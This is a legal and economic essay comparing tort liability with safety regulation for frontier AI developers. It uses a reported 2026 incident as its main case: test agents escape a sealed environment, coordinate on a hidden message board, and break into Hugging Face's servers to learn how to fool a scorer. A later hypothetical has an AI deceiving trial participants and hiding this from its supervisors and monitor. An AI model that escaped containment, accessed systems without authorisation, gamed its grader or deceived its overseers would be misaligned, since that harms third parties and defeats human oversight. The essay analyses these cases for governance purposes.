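# Liability versus ex ante regulation as tools for governing AI risk

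## How a damages claim and a safety regulator would each deal with an AI accident

Liability and ex ante regulation are two ways for the law to make AI developers careful. Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm one has caused. Courts enforce it after the harm occurs, when a victim sues. Ex ante regulation consists of public rules that apply before any harm occurs, such as licences, mandatory tests, audits and safety plans. Aviation, nuclear power, driving and food production all operate under both. Scholars and legislators still disagree about which instrument should be the main one for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

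Most liability for accidents comes from tort law, the part of civil law that lets people sue over injuries whether or not they had a contract with whoever caused them. In the United States, each state has its own tort law, made largely by judges, case by case, though legislatures can change it by statute. Tort law covers new technologies by default, while a regulator has only the powers a legislature has given it.

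### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is a model that works through a long task by itself, running code and using software tools. These agents were taking a test of hacking skill in an environment that OpenAI intended to be sealed, with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products have. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they escaped that environment, reached the internet, and left messages for one another through a system that OpenAI had not meant for that use. Between 11 and 13 July, without any person telling them to, they worked their way into Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data.

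METR and Redwood Research, two groups that study risks from AI systems, examined the agents' records at OpenAI's request. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that they identified about 1,200 agents on the improvised message board, about 700 of which took part in the attack. The agents had already found a way to produce the test's answers without solving the problems. The two groups concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it.

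The dates before the attack matter as much to a lawyer as the attack itself. An OpenAI team noticed forbidden internet access and message-board activity in late May. On 5 July, after the agents caused an outage, the security team opened an incident and closed the weaknesses it knew of, and the company restarted the tests. By 8 July the agents had a message board again. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July. OpenAI says its own staff made the connection on 20 July and then notified Hugging Face. Stanciuc (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*, reports instead that Hugging Face told OpenAI.

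### The claim for damages

If Hugging Face sued for its losses, it would ordinarily claim negligence. It would have to show that OpenAI owed it a duty of care, that OpenAI breached that duty by failing to take reasonable care, and that the breach caused a harm the law recognises. The court would then value the harm in money.

A claimant should have little trouble showing that the company owed a duty of care. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that everyone owes reasonable care to people whose person or property their activities foreseeably put at risk, even without a contract. In one of its hypothetical examples, which is close to the real case, researchers at an AI company prompt a model to write a computer worm to see what it can do, and the worm escapes the test environment and damages machines around the world. The paper,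 published two years before the event, says it is plausible that existing tort law would make such a company pay.

The parties will still argue over foreseeability, because courts usually refuse to impose liability for injuries that nobody could have foreseen. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, argues in a suit of his own that the attack was foreseeable, Stanciuc writes. Bonta points out that OpenAI had been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI described the incident in July as "unprecedented". An attack can be both unprecedented and legally foreseeable, because a claimant generally has to show only that the kind of harm was foreseeable, not that anyone could have predicted several hundred agents organising themselves on a message board.

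Most of a trial would focus on breach. Hugging Face would start with the sighting in late May and the restart in July. It would add that OpenAI's monitoring missed the intrusion for about a week, and that OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states in a section heading that the company's production guardrails would have detected the incident as unsafe. A jury would naturally ask why those guardrails were off. OpenAI's answer is that such tests measure what a model can do, which requires running it with reduced safeguards. That is a fair reason to loosen the controls on the model, but it is also a reason to contain it more securely and monitor it more closely. OpenAI also says that the leaders who handled the incident of 5 July did not know of the message board or understand what the agents' communication meant. This looks like a weak defence to negligence, because the test is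 what a reasonably run company would have noticed. OpenAI has conceded that, "with the benefit of hindsight", some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Its best argument would mainly be that the importance of those signals was clear only in hindsight.

Courts also treat a company's failure to follow safety standards that its competitors follow as strong evidence of negligence. OpenAI's spokesman told CBS News that every major AI laboratory has identified the same challenge. If so, a claimant may struggle to point to an established practice that OpenAI ignored, although a court could still find that the whole industry had been careless.

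Causation is often the hardest element to prove in AI cases, but it is unusually simple in the Hugging Face case. Van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of a criminal who uses an AI system to steal someone's bank login, where the victim may never learn that AI was involved, let alone whose. In the Hugging Face case, the developer, OpenAI, publicly accepted responsibility within days, and records of the agents' reasoning and actions survive. No outside criminal misused the agents, so the court would not have to decide whether a third party's misuse breaks the chain of causation. OpenAI also could not plead that the agents acted on their own, because California passed a statute in 2025 that rules out that defence, as Lotz (2026) notes in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI could still argue that Hugging Face was partly at fault, since the agents exploited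 flaws in Hugging Face's own software.

The harm was real but modest. Hugging Face confirmed that the intruders accessed five customer datasets and that its models, applications and software packages were otherwise unaffected, according to *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, a report in the Vietnamese newspaper SGGP. Hugging Face's provable losses would probably consist of investigation, repairs and staff time. These are financial losses without property damage, which many states allow claimants to recover in negligence only in limited circumstances. The claim could therefore run into difficulty over harm, the element that looks most obvious to a layman.

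Two other routes would spare Hugging Face at least part of the argument over reasonable care. One is strict liability, which makes a party pay for harm it caused even if it took all reasonable care. Courts apply it to abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area. In deciding whether an activity qualifies, they weigh how large the risk is, how far reasonable care can reduce it, how much the activity is worth to society and how common it is. Few firms let highly capable hacking agents loose in a test, which helps Hugging Face. It also helps that the agents were still in OpenAI's hands, because courts seldom apply this rule to a manufacturer once the dangerous thing has left its control. But the evidence that makes negligence plausible weakens the case for strict liability. If better isolation and ordinary production monitoring would have stopped the attack,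 then reasonable care can reduce the risk, and the activity looks less abnormally dangerous. Courts are also slow to apply strict liability to new kinds of activity.

Under product liability law, a claimant can allege that a product had a defective design or lacked an adequate warning. Depending on the state, the standard is close to strict liability or close to negligence. The law applies only to products, and it is unsettled whether software counts as one. Van der Merwe and colleagues found little case law in 2024, and the most common answer was that software is not a product unless it forms part of a physical one. A complaint over harm from ChatGPT, described by Tech Observer, nevertheless pleads strict product liability for both design defect and failure to warn. Even if courts accept that theory, it fits the Hugging Face case badly, because the model that led the attack was an internal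 research model that OpenAI had never sold.

Whatever legal theory it rests on, such a claim would most likely end in a settlement. The great majority of viable tort claims settle before judgment, and those that do not can take years. A settlement would compensate Hugging Face and might well make OpenAI more careful, but other developers would not learn from it what reasonable care requires when testing an agent.

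Two suits over the incident have been filed, but neither is the damages claim discussed here. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a public interest law group, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September 2026 under California's Unfair Competition Law. It told the court that responding to the incident had diverted its work and resources, and it wants an injunction against unauthorised access to other people's computers, Lotz reports. OpenAI says the suit has no merit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). Bonta sued on 16 November, accusing OpenAI of misleading the public about its testing and of creating a public nuisance, roughly an unreasonable interference with the community's safety. He wants an injunction, the surrender of profits and fines of $2,500 per violation. The total fine depends almost entirely on how violations are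 counted. Stanciuc writes that OpenAI told the state it had lost control of agents in testing more than 80 times. Counting each time as one violation gives about $200,000, but counting every misled user would give a far larger figure.

In July, Hugging Face demanded $100 million and the release of the agents' records for researchers to study, without filing a lawsuit, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*. A court would award damages only for losses the company could prove.

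### The regulator

A safety regulator could have acted in the spring, before anyone had a loss to sue over. Under a licensing regime, OpenAI would have needed permission to run highly capable agents on a hacking test with reduced safeguards. Officials would have asked how the isolation worked, who was watching and what would make staff stop the test. A lighter regime would not require permission but would set a standard, for instance that internal tests must run under the same monitoring as public products. If the heading in OpenAI's technical report is right, following that rule would have exposed the attack early. However, the agency would have had to think of the rule before July, which would have been much harder than writing it now.

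An inspector who visited between the outage of 4 July and the restart could have asked why agents meant to have no internet access had been on the internet. A duty to report escapes from a test environment might have brought the late May observation to an official's attention. But inspection and reporting both depend on what the company itself knows, and here the people who saw the early signs and those who ran the July response had different information. A reporting duty does at least give a company a reason to make sure such news reaches senior managers.

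After the attack, a regulator could order OpenAI to stop the tests until it had fixed the environment, and could fine it for breaking the rules. Neither step requires a victim, a provable loss or a finding about causation. But a fine goes to the state, so Hugging Face would still need a damages claim to recover its costs.

Very few of these powers existed in the United States in July 2026. No federal statute required a licence to train or test a frontier model, and no agency had authority to inspect such a test or halt it in advance. The closest state law was California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency office, normally within 15 days, with civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The act's definition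 of such an incident mostly covers death, bodily injury or a materially increased risk of catastrophe, so it is arguable whether a theft of test data would qualify.

Officials therefore had to rely on general powers. City & State PA (2026) reported in August that Pennsylvania's attorney general had joined a coalition of 15 states that called on OpenAI for more transparency. Bonta issued a subpoena in September and says he received mostly public information, blog posts and redacted documents. A lawsuit gives him discovery, which lets each side compel the other to produce documents and testimony. The closest equivalent to an inspection was the work of METR and Redwood, which OpenAI had limited to the events of 7 to 13 July. The injunctions that Bonta and the advocacy group want would in effect be safety rules for one company, written by a judge after the accident. The incident has also strengthened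 calls for federal legislation.

### Two positions on which should lead

Van der Merwe and colleagues write that, if forced to choose between administrative regulation and tort law, "we should probably choose the former". They argue that damages cannot deter a harm larger than the company's resources, that some harms to society never lead to a lawsuit, and that doctrine develops slowly because so many cases settle. They also worry that the developers who press ahead fastest under a liability regime will be those who most underrate their own risks, which is a reason to require certain precautions of everyone, whatever they believe. In their view, tort law fills the gap until regulation arrives and remains useful afterwards. Courts treat a broken safety rule as strong evidence of negligence, which gives companies another reason to comply, and a developer that has obeyed the rules can still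 be held liable if reasonable care required more.

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, argues that developers impose risks on other people without bearing the cost, and that liability makes them bear it. He wants legislatures to enact strict liability in advance, with insurance requirements that grow with a model's dangerous capabilities. He would also allow punitive damages, on top of compensation, when a small accident shows that a far larger one could have happened. He argues that regulators know less about the technology than the companies do, and that nobody can yet write rules that would make an arbitrarily capable system safe. A developer that expects to pay for whatever goes wrong has a reason to look for precautions that no rule mentions. Weil accepts that the scheme works poorly if catastrophe comes without smaller accidents first, and that election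 interference, international competition and the release of open models need other tools.

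## The economic theory of choosing between liability and regulation

Van der Merwe and colleagues and Weil disagree about who understands AI risk best and how effective damages can be when the harm is enormous. Economists were comparing liability and regulation on these points decades before anyone drafted an AI statute. In the standard account, *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) argues that the choice should depend on four factors: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run.

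### The four determinants and a frontier developer

Liability leaves the choice of precautions to the firm, so it works best where the firm knows more about the danger than an official would. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) gives the example of someone chopping down a tree in a back garden. No agency could know how likely that tree is to hit the neighbour's garage. Regulation works better where everybody knows the danger, as with speeding past a school, or where judging it takes expertise that an agency can gather more easily than a firm. A frontier developer has the model, the test results and the records of its agents. This favours liability fairly strongly for everyday failures, but only weakly for catastrophic risks, because developers cannot estimate those with much confidence either. A company can also hold information that its decision-makers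 lack, as happened at OpenAI before the Hugging Face attack.

Ability to pay matters because a firm has no financial reason to prevent the part of a loss that it could never cover. Shavell's examples are hotel fires, dam collapses and nuclear accidents. For AI, limited ability to pay is the strongest reason to prefer regulation when the potential loss is catastrophic, but it gives no reason to prefer regulation for a loss the size of Hugging Face's.

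Victims may fail to sue because they cannot trace the harm to its source, because it appears only after many years, or because it is spread so thinly that no single victim would find a lawsuit worthwhile. Among AI harms, the Hugging Face attack was easy to trace, but a theft committed with an AI system's help may not be. On balance, the chance that victims will not sue favours regulation, but only moderately, since the victims of a large and visible accident have a strong reason to look for someone to sue.

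Administrative cost, the weakest of the four considerations, favours liability because courts act mostly after harm occurs, while an agency has to inspect even firms that will never hurt anyone. *Product Safety Regulation and the Law of Torts* similarly argues that tort law suits very unlikely events because it may be cheaper to administer. That is sensible for rare accidents with ordinary damages, but much less persuasive for rare catastrophes, where the savings on inspectors would be tiny compared with the damages that nobody could collect. There are also few frontier developers, so inspecting all of them would not cost much.

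Two of them therefore favour liability and two favour regulation, and counting them settles nothing.

### The model

Shavell's formal model puts the first three on a common scale. Society wants each firm to minimise

x + p(x)h

where x is the firm's spending on care, p(x) is the chance of an accident given that spending, and h is the harm an accident would do. More care makes an accident less likely, but each extra dollar helps less than the one before. The ideal is to keep spending until the last dollar of care prevents exactly one dollar of expected harm, which means that a firm capable of more harm should take more care.

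Each firm knows the harm it poses, h. The regulator knows only how h varies across the industry, so it has to set one standard for every firm. Without liability, the best standard is the level of care that would be ideal for a firm posing the average harm. Firms that are less dangerous than average then spend too much on care, and more dangerous firms spend too little.

Under liability each firm chooses its own level of care, but it minimises a different sum:

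x + q p(x) min(h, y)

Here q is the chance that a victim sues, y is the firm's assets, and min(h, y) is the smaller of the harm h and the assets. This is strict liability, because the firm pays however careful it was. If q is less than 1, or y is less than h, the firm takes too little care. It still adjusts its care to the harm it could cause, spending more as h rises until h exceeds its assets.

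Whether liability or regulation works better alone depends on how much q and y weaken the incentive and how much firms differ. A single standard does little damage when firms are similar, which favours regulating frontier developers to the extent that they build similar systems in similar ways.

Society can also use both instruments at once. Each firm must then meet the standard and pay for any harm it causes, so it takes the required level of care or the level that liability would induce, whichever is higher.

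### Three firms

Suppose a firm can spend $0, $2 million or $5 million on care, which leaves an accident risk of 10, 4 or 1 percent respectively. Firm A could do $20 million of harm and could pay for it in full. Firm B could do $60 million of harm but has only $10 million in assets. Firm C could do $1 billion of harm and could pay for it in full. Victims always sue, so q is 1. Shavell gives every firm the same assets, but they differ here to make it easier to see which firm each instrument affects.

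Ideally, A would spend nothing on care, since its expected harm without any care is only $2 million. B would spend $2 million and C would spend $5 million. The table gives the cost of care plus expected harm for each firm, in millions of dollars.

| | Firm A | Firm B | Firm C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal care | 2.0 | 4.4 | 15.0 | 21.4 |
| Liability alone | 2.0 | 6.0 | 15.0 | 23.0 |
| Best single standard ($5 million of care) | 5.2 | 5.6 | 15.0 | 25.8 |
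| Middle standard ($2 million) plus liability | 2.8 | 4.4 | 15.0 | 22.2 |

Liability alone leads A and C to take exactly the right amount of care. It fails with B because B can lose no more than $10 million. Spending $2 million on care would cut the damages B expects to pay from $1 million to $0.4 million, so B spends nothing.

Regulation alone has to be strict because of firm C. The average harm across the three firms is $360 million, and $5 million of care is ideal for a firm that would cause that much harm. Lowering the standard to $2 million would save $3.6 million at A and B but add $27 million in costs at C.

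Once liability applies as well, C spends $5 million whatever the standard is, so the regulator can set the standard for A and B alone. Their average harm is $40 million, and the best common level of spending for them is $2 million. Shavell shows more generally that the best standard under joint use reflects the average harm only of the firms that would otherwise do less than it requires. Those are the less dangerous firms, so the standard is lower than it would be under regulation alone. The combination still falls $0.8 million short of the ideal, because A has to take care that is not worth its cost.

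If C's assets are instead $90 million and nothing else changes, C stops at $2 million of care. Going to $5 million would cost it $3 million and cut its risk by three percentage points, which is worth doing only if C has more than $100 million to lose. The combined regime with the middle standard now costs $49.2 million, and the regulator has to go back to requiring $5 million from everyone, for a total of $25.8 million. Liability then adds nothing, because no firm does more than the rule requires. C would also stop at $2 million if it were fully solvent but victims sued less than 10 percent of the time.

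Joint use can also do worse than liability alone. If B had $60 million instead of $10 million, liability alone would lead all three firms to the ideal, and any standard above zero would only make A waste money.

Partial solvency can weaken care more than the example suggests. C takes ideal care with little more than a tenth of what it would need to pay in full, but only because it has just three levels of care to choose from. Suppose another $5 million would cut the risk from 1 percent to 0.3 percent. Society would gain, because C's total cost would fall from $15 million to $13 million, but C would spend the money only if it had more than about $714 million to lose. A firm with limited assets drops the last and most expensive precautions first, and a developer whose models could cause a catastrophe may need many precautions of that kind.

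In Shavell's numerical example, many firms choose from a continuous range of care, and the harm they could do is spread evenly between $10,000 and $100,000. Under regulation alone, the best standard is $86.12 of care. When liability is added and firms have assets of $80,000 and a 90 percent chance of being sued, the best standard falls to $70 and affects only firms that could do less than about $13,000 of harm. With assets of $70,000 and a 65 percent chance of suit, it is $76. With $60,000 and 50 percent, it returns to $86.12 and liability adds nothing, so liability can stop being useful well before firms have no assets or victims stop suing.

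The analysis so far assumes that each firm knows its own risk. Shavell also considers a version in which part of the harm is common to all firms and only the regulator knows how large it is. If firms underestimate that part, liability makes them less careful than they should be even when they can pay in full, and the case for a strict standard becomes stronger. If they overestimate it by enough, they already take too much care and the best standard is zero. Van der Merwe and colleagues worry that the most optimistic developers will press ahead fastest. Regulation can correct that optimism only if the regulator knows something the developers do not, as it might if it received incident reports from all of them.

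### The cost of checking

The model leaves out administrative cost, which Shavell (2012) took up in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*. Suppose a sprinkler system costs a restaurant $2,000 and cuts the risk of a $100,000 fire from 4 percent to 1 percent. The system reduces expected harm by $3,000, so restaurants should install it. If checking whether a restaurant has sprinklers costs $500, a regulator that inspects every restaurant spends $500 on each. Under negligence, a court checks only after a fire. The threat of paying $100,000 is enough to make restaurants install sprinklers, after which only 1 percent have a fire, so the expected cost of checking is $5 per restaurant.

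Random inspections narrow the gap in enforcement costs between regulation and liability but don't close it. When restaurants comply with a negligence rule, there are fewer fires and so fewer cases to examine, whereas an inspector has to keep visiting at the same rate to maintain compliance. Because courts look at so few cases, they can examine each one much more thoroughly. Shavell infers that a firm that has met a regulation should still face negligence claims, since it would be too expensive for an agency to check everything that a court would.

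The argument assumes that courts and inspectors are equally accurate, that firms can pay damages, and that checking costs the same before and after an accident. Checking afterward may be harder if, for example, a fire destroys the evidence. The evidence may be better after an AI accident if the agent's records survive, because a court could examine them in far more detail than a routine inspection would.

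The cost of verifying compliance can reverse the result in the three-firm example. The combined regime beats liability alone by only $0.8 million, so liability alone would be better for society if verification cost more than about $267,000 per firm. But when firm C has only $90 million, liability alone costs $50 million and the strict standard costs $25.8 million, so regulation would still be worthwhile if verification cost $8 million per firm. Shavell's enforcement argument is therefore most useful where liability already works reasonably well. It is a good reason not to inspect for every minor fault in a chatbot, but it only weakly supports leaving the most dangerous tests uninspected.

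### Regulation as protection against mistaken courts

The arguments for regulation so far all assume that liability is too weak. In *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009) argue for regulation for the opposite reason, that liability can deter firms too strongly. In their model, every victim sues and every firm can pay. Some firms are unsafe and should take a precaution, while others are safe enough that the precaution would be wasteful. After an accident, the court can tell whether the firm took the precaution, but it sometimes misjudges whether the firm needed it.

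Suppose a precaution costs $4 million, an unsafe firm that skips it has a 10 percent chance of an accident, and courts correctly identify an unsafe firm 80 percent of the time. Damages must be at least $50 million to make the precaution worth taking, because 10 percent of 80 percent of $50 million is $4 million. Suppose also that a safe firm has a 5 percent chance of an accident and that courts wrongly judge it unsafe 20 percent of the time. The safe firm rightly skips the precaution, but it still faces expected damages of $0.5 million and stays out of the market if its profits would be smaller than that.

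Keeping safe firms away is a loss to society only if their work is worth more to other people than the firms can earn from it, as may be true of a new vaccine. If firms capture the full value of what they do, strict liability with damages equal to harm produces the ideal result without a regulator, even if courts often misjudge which firms are safe. Schwartzstein and Shleifer also assume that the government cannot subsidise valuable activity. If both conditions hold and court errors are frequent enough to keep safe firms away, a regulator can help by classifying firms in advance and limiting the damages that the safe ones would face.

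How far to limit damages for firms that the regulator classifies as safe depends on the unsafe firms it wrongly includes. If the unsafe firms' work would benefit society even without the precaution, all firms classified as safe should have full immunity. If that work would do more harm than good, damages for firms classified as safe should be lower but not zero. Schwartzstein and Shleifer suggest that immunity might be right for vaccines and other medicines but not for aeroplanes.

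AI developers could plausibly claim that they create far more value than they capture. But classifying firms by safety helps only if the regulator is good at telling safe firms from unsafe ones before anything goes wrong, and nobody can yet do this reliably for frontier models. If a wrongly approved model could cause a disaster, the theory supports at most reducing the damages a developer owes, not granting it immunity merely because it has published a safety plan.

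### Liability that a developer passes on

These economic models treat the firm that causes an accident as a single decision-maker, but AI developers often sell access to their models to other companies, which build products on them. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy 2026) analyzes one provider selling to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use its AI model in a customer-service chatbot. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency bears the cost. The provider still has a reason to invest in safety, because agencies will pay more for a safer model. But it may invest too little, because it receives only part of the benefit that agencies get from its investment.

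Tsoy then finds that safety investment does not change if the law moves some of the agency's liability to the provider. Suppose accidents cost an agency $100,000 a year and the law shifts $40,000 of that to the provider. The provider raises its access fee by $40,000. A safety improvement that halves the number of accidents is worth $50,000 to the two companies together both before and after the change, and they divide the gain according to the same bargaining power.

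The result holds only if the law redistributes existing liability without changing the total. Tsoy finds that new liability can raise or lower investment. It makes each avoided accident worth more, which encourages safety work. It also makes the business less profitable, so firms sell less and have less reason to invest. The first effect is stronger when safety work can prevent most accidents, and the second when many would happen anyway.

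The level of liability also matters in *AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (2026), where the developer of a medical tool chooses its price and its accuracy for two types of patient. When expected use falls for one type, the developer can cut the price and shift investment towards accuracy for those patients. This is compatible with Tsoy's result because the amount of liability changes here, not just who bears it first.

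Several other assumptions make liability easy to pass on in Tsoy's model. The provider charges by the token, the unit of text that an AI model processes. It negotiates with each customer over both the fee and the customer's own spending on safety, so it can deal with careless customers by contract. Small businesses that accept a posted price do not negotiate this way. Tsoy also assumes that customers are alike and bear the accident costs in full. If a customer could not pay its victims, moving the claim to a wealthier developer would create new liability, because the developer would make payments that nobody would otherwise have made. Victims' ability to sue the developer may therefore matter a great deal when the company that deployed the AI model is nearly bankrupt.

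In this model, by contrast, a mandatory minimum level of safety never reduces total safety investment, and it increases investment when the minimum is above what the market would have provided. However, too strict a rule can drive the provider out of business. Tsoy's analysis covers ordinary errors and excludes catastrophic risk. It also does not describe an internal test like the one that led to the Hugging Face break-in, because an unreleased model has no customers with whom a developer could bargain over fees.

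## Developers who cannot pay and losses too large to compensate

A party is judgment-proof when it cannot pay the full damages a court could award. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of someone with $30,000 who causes a $100,000 accident. Like firm B in the three-firm example, he ignores the $70,000 of harm he could not pay for.

Suppose an AI developer has $50 billion to lose and could cause a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. It would bear only 5 percent of the harm. A precaution that cuts the risk of catastrophe from 1 percent to 0.5 percent would reduce expected harm by $5 billion, but it would reduce the developer's expected loss by only $250 million. The developer would therefore not spend $400 million on the precaution, although society would gain more than twelve times that amount.

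The incentive is weaker still for precautions that make a catastrophe smaller but no less likely, such as a plan for shutting down a runaway system quickly. Cutting the harm from $1 trillion to $100 billion would save society $900 billion if the catastrophe came, but it would save the developer nothing because either sum would bankrupt it. The threat of damages therefore gives the developer no reason to pay for such a precaution unless it could bring the harm below $50 billion.

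Limited assets also encourage firms to do things they should not do at all. In Shavell's example, a utility with assets of $100 million builds a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses. For an AI developer, the equivalent decision is whether to train or release a model.

The problem is less severe under negligence than under strict liability. Under strict liability, the $400 million precaution only halves the developer's expected bill of $500 million (1 percent of $50 billion), so it saves less than it costs. Under negligence, a developer that has taken reasonable care owes nothing, so the same precaution removes the whole bill and the developer buys it. Shavell proves that some firms too poor to take proper care under strict liability will take it under negligence, although the poorest take too little care under both.

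This is awkward for Weil, who wants strict liability largely because of catastrophic risk. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, a 2024 podcast interview, he argues that courts ask too narrow a question in negligence cases. After a car accident, they ask whether the driver was speeding or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the danger to pedestrians. A court is similarly unlikely to find that a developer should not have built a model. And since nobody knows how to make the most capable systems reliably safe, a victim may be unable to name a precaution that would have prevented the injury. The advantage of negligence therefore applies to precautions that a court would recognise, such as isolating a test environment, but negligence does little to influence the decision to build or release a model.

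### What a valuation is worth after a catastrophe

Some AI developers could pay for a very large loss, but others probably could not. Trout (2025), who works for an AI insurer, considers in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* which developers could absorb an unexpected liability of $20 billion, which he takes to be about the most that a single company can insure commercially. He finds it extremely unlikely that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta or Amazon would be unable to pay, since each has assets in the hundreds of billions. The liability would plausibly bankrupt start-ups such as Mistral and Cohere, whose annualised revenues in mid-2025 were about $30 million and $100 million. He is unsure about OpenAI and Anthropic, which might raise the money from investors or might lose their investors.

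An AI company may be unable to pay damages anywhere near its valuation after a catastrophe. OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when Trout wrote, and investors value it far more highly now. These valuations are estimates of future profits, which depend on customers, staff and permission to operate, and a catastrophe could take away all three. Much of a start-up's value lies in its algorithms, its brand and the knowledge of its employees, who in California can leave for a competitor at any time. To pay damages, the company would have to sell assets or issue shares just as buyers lost interest in both. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil 2026) therefore measures ability to pay by liquidation value, roughly what a company's assets would fetch if it were broken up, and argues that judgments above that value "deter nothing".

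The owners would also lose their equity, which gives them a reason to be careful even if nobody sues. That reason is limited, because the $300 billion in equity is less than a third of the $1 trillion in harm. If the equity would be lost anyway, the threat of a lawsuit adds to the owners' incentive only to the extent that there would be assets left to collect.

The largest companies have other businesses that could survive an AI disaster, so they would take into account a substantial part of a $1 trillion loss. A start-up with $100 million would take into account only 0.01 percent of it. Neither could cover a disaster on the scale of COVID-19, which Weil says cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion.

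Small developers matter more when they release open-weight models. They publish the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so that anyone can run and modify the model, and they cannot withdraw it afterwards. A small company can therefore put a capable model into wide use without the data centres or revenue it would need to serve all the users itself, and it may have closed down by the time someone is hurt. Victims have nobody worth suing when the developer of an open-weight model also has few assets. Meta has released such models too, but it could pay very large damages.

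Even a solvent developer may avoid paying damages if it is based abroad. Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, points out that a judgment may be hard to enforce against a developer with few assets in the country where the injuries occur. He suggests treaties under which countries would enforce one another's judgments.

Trout concludes, to his own surprise, that judgment-proofness is not the industry's most important problem. His gut feeling is that Sam Altman and Elon Musk would not act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of a major accident. He suspects that the race for market share and founders' overconfidence affect their decisions more. That is plausible for accidents of that size, but his test considers only losses that insurers could cover, and developers' limited assets matter most for larger ones.

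### Charging for the catastrophe that did not happen

Weil would use punitive damages to charge developers for a catastrophe before it happens, when a smaller accident reveals the risk. In his example, an AI system running a clinical trial of a risky new drug cannot recruit enough participants honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part. It hides this from its human supervisors and from the AI system that monitors it. The drug makes the participants seriously ill, and they sue.

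Weil supposes that 100 participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, for a total of $10 million in ordinary compensation. The jury then finds that the deployment also had a 0.2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe too large to compensate, with average harm of $1 trillion. The expected harm from that risk is $2 billion. Each participant receives an equal share of that, $20 million, in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

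The 0.2 percent has to be the risk the developer should have seen when it chose to deploy the system, because by the time of the trial everybody knows the catastrophe did not occur. Weil would also make the award depend on how closely the fraud and the catastrophe are connected. Punitive damages should be high if the measures that would have prevented the fraud would also have made a catastrophe much less likely, but there is little reason to award them if those measures would not have reduced the risk of catastrophe.

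Someone must also decide which losses count as too large to compensate. Weil would start with a low threshold because, in 2024, he understood that the largest insurance policies covered about $10 billion. Developers could raise the threshold by showing that they could buy more coverage. A developer with a $100 billion policy would face punitive damages only for the risk of losses above that amount. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, also discusses paying part of the punitive damages into a fund for AI safety, which would reduce the windfall to victims without reducing what the developer pays.

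American law would not currently allow most of this. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, and the developer in the example may have been merely careless, or careful and unlucky. The Supreme Court has also held that due process limits the ratio of punitive to compensatory damages, and the award in the example is 200 times the compensation. Weil acknowledges that courts are reluctant to allow high multiples, although he says some precedents support them.

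The economic argument for a high ratio of punitive to compensatory damages is that it corrects for victims who never sue. If only one victim in ten sues, compensatory damages make the wrongdoer pay for a tenth of the harm, and multiplying them by ten corrects the incentive whether or not anyone was malicious. Shavell and the economist A. Mitchell Polinsky made a similar argument decades ago, but courts did not adopt it. Weil thinks they are unlikely to adopt his version either. One explanation he offers is that punitive damages also express society's disapproval, and many people think it is wrong to punish a defendant who did nothing disgraceful.

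A state legislature could remove the requirement of malice or recklessness, but not a constitutional limit. Weil suggests that a statute warning developers in advance might satisfy much of the Supreme Court's concern with fair notice. Such a warning addresses surprise better than it addresses the size of the award, because a developer that knew about the statute could still object to paying 200 times the harm it caused.

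### Whether near misses will come, and what they would prove

Even with the law changed, the award in the clinical trial example would make the developer pay for the whole risk only if the deployment was certain to cause a near miss. Suppose a similar deployment had a 10 percent chance of causing an accident that victims could sue over. The developer would then expect to pay $200 million for imposing $2 billion of expected harm. To restore the incentive, the award would have to be $20 billion, which is 2,000 times the compensation and as much as Trout thinks any company can insure. The award would then run into the problem it was meant to solve, that developers cannot pay for the largest losses. The same happens if the risk is large. A 6 percent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe is $60 billion of expected harm, more than a developer with $50 billion could pay. Weil accepts that some risks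 are high enough to make the punitive award itself uncollectable.

The more troubling possibility is that no near miss occurs, because a system capable of causing a catastrophe might also be able to behave well until it can succeed. AXRP's interviewer, Daniel Filan, worries about systems that are either harmless or dangerous and undetected. Weil replies that many misaligned systems, meaning ones that pursue goals their developers did not intend, would fall between the two. Some would pursue only a narrow task and have no reason to avoid being caught after finishing it. Others would try to seize resources and fail. He adds that the threat of liability can deter developers as long as they expect near misses to be likely, even if it works so well that no one ever has to pay damages.

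Weil's punitive damages scheme depends on what developers believe. Developers who are confident that their systems will not cause a small accident that reveals the larger risk have little reason to worry about punitive damages, however large the catastrophe might be. Weil would use other policies to address risks that give no warning.

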